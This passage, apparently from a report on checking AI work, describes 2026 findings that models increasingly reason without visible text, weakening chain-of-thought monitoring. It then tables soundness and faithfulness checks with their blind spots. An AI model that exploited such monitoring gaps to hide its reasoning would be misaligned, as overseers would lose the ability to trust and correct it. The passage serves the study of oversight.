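Despite these weaknesses, internal checks may become more important, because the text may contain less of the reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) and a Chinese news report on its findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控* (2026), report that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. They report that GPT-6 Astra can do mathematics this way that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for earlier models. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model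 lifecycle?* (2026) found that this ability grows as models get better at predicting text during initial training, so it will probably keep growing.

### The checks compared

| Check | What it tests | What it needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Soundness: whether a formal statement follows from the axioms | A formal statement and proof | A statement that differs from the intended one; errors in the written proof |
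| Running code | Soundness: whether a program works on the inputs tried | The code, a suitable machine and known correct outputs | Faults on other inputs; properties nobody tested |
| Repeating an experiment | Soundness: whether the result recurs | The data, materials and method | Flaws in the design, which recur as well |
| Opening a cited source | Soundness: whether the source exists and supports the claim | Access, time and often expertise | Errors in the source itself |
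| Asking again without a hint | Faithfulness: whether the hint changed the answer | A suspected influence that someone can remove | Influences nobody suspected |
| Cutting the reasoning short | Faithfulness: whether the later text changed the answer | Control over the model's output | What produced the early answer |
| Probe | Faithfulness: whether activations resemble those in labelled cases | Access to the model's internals and many labelled cases | New kinds of influence; whether the model used the information that the probe found |
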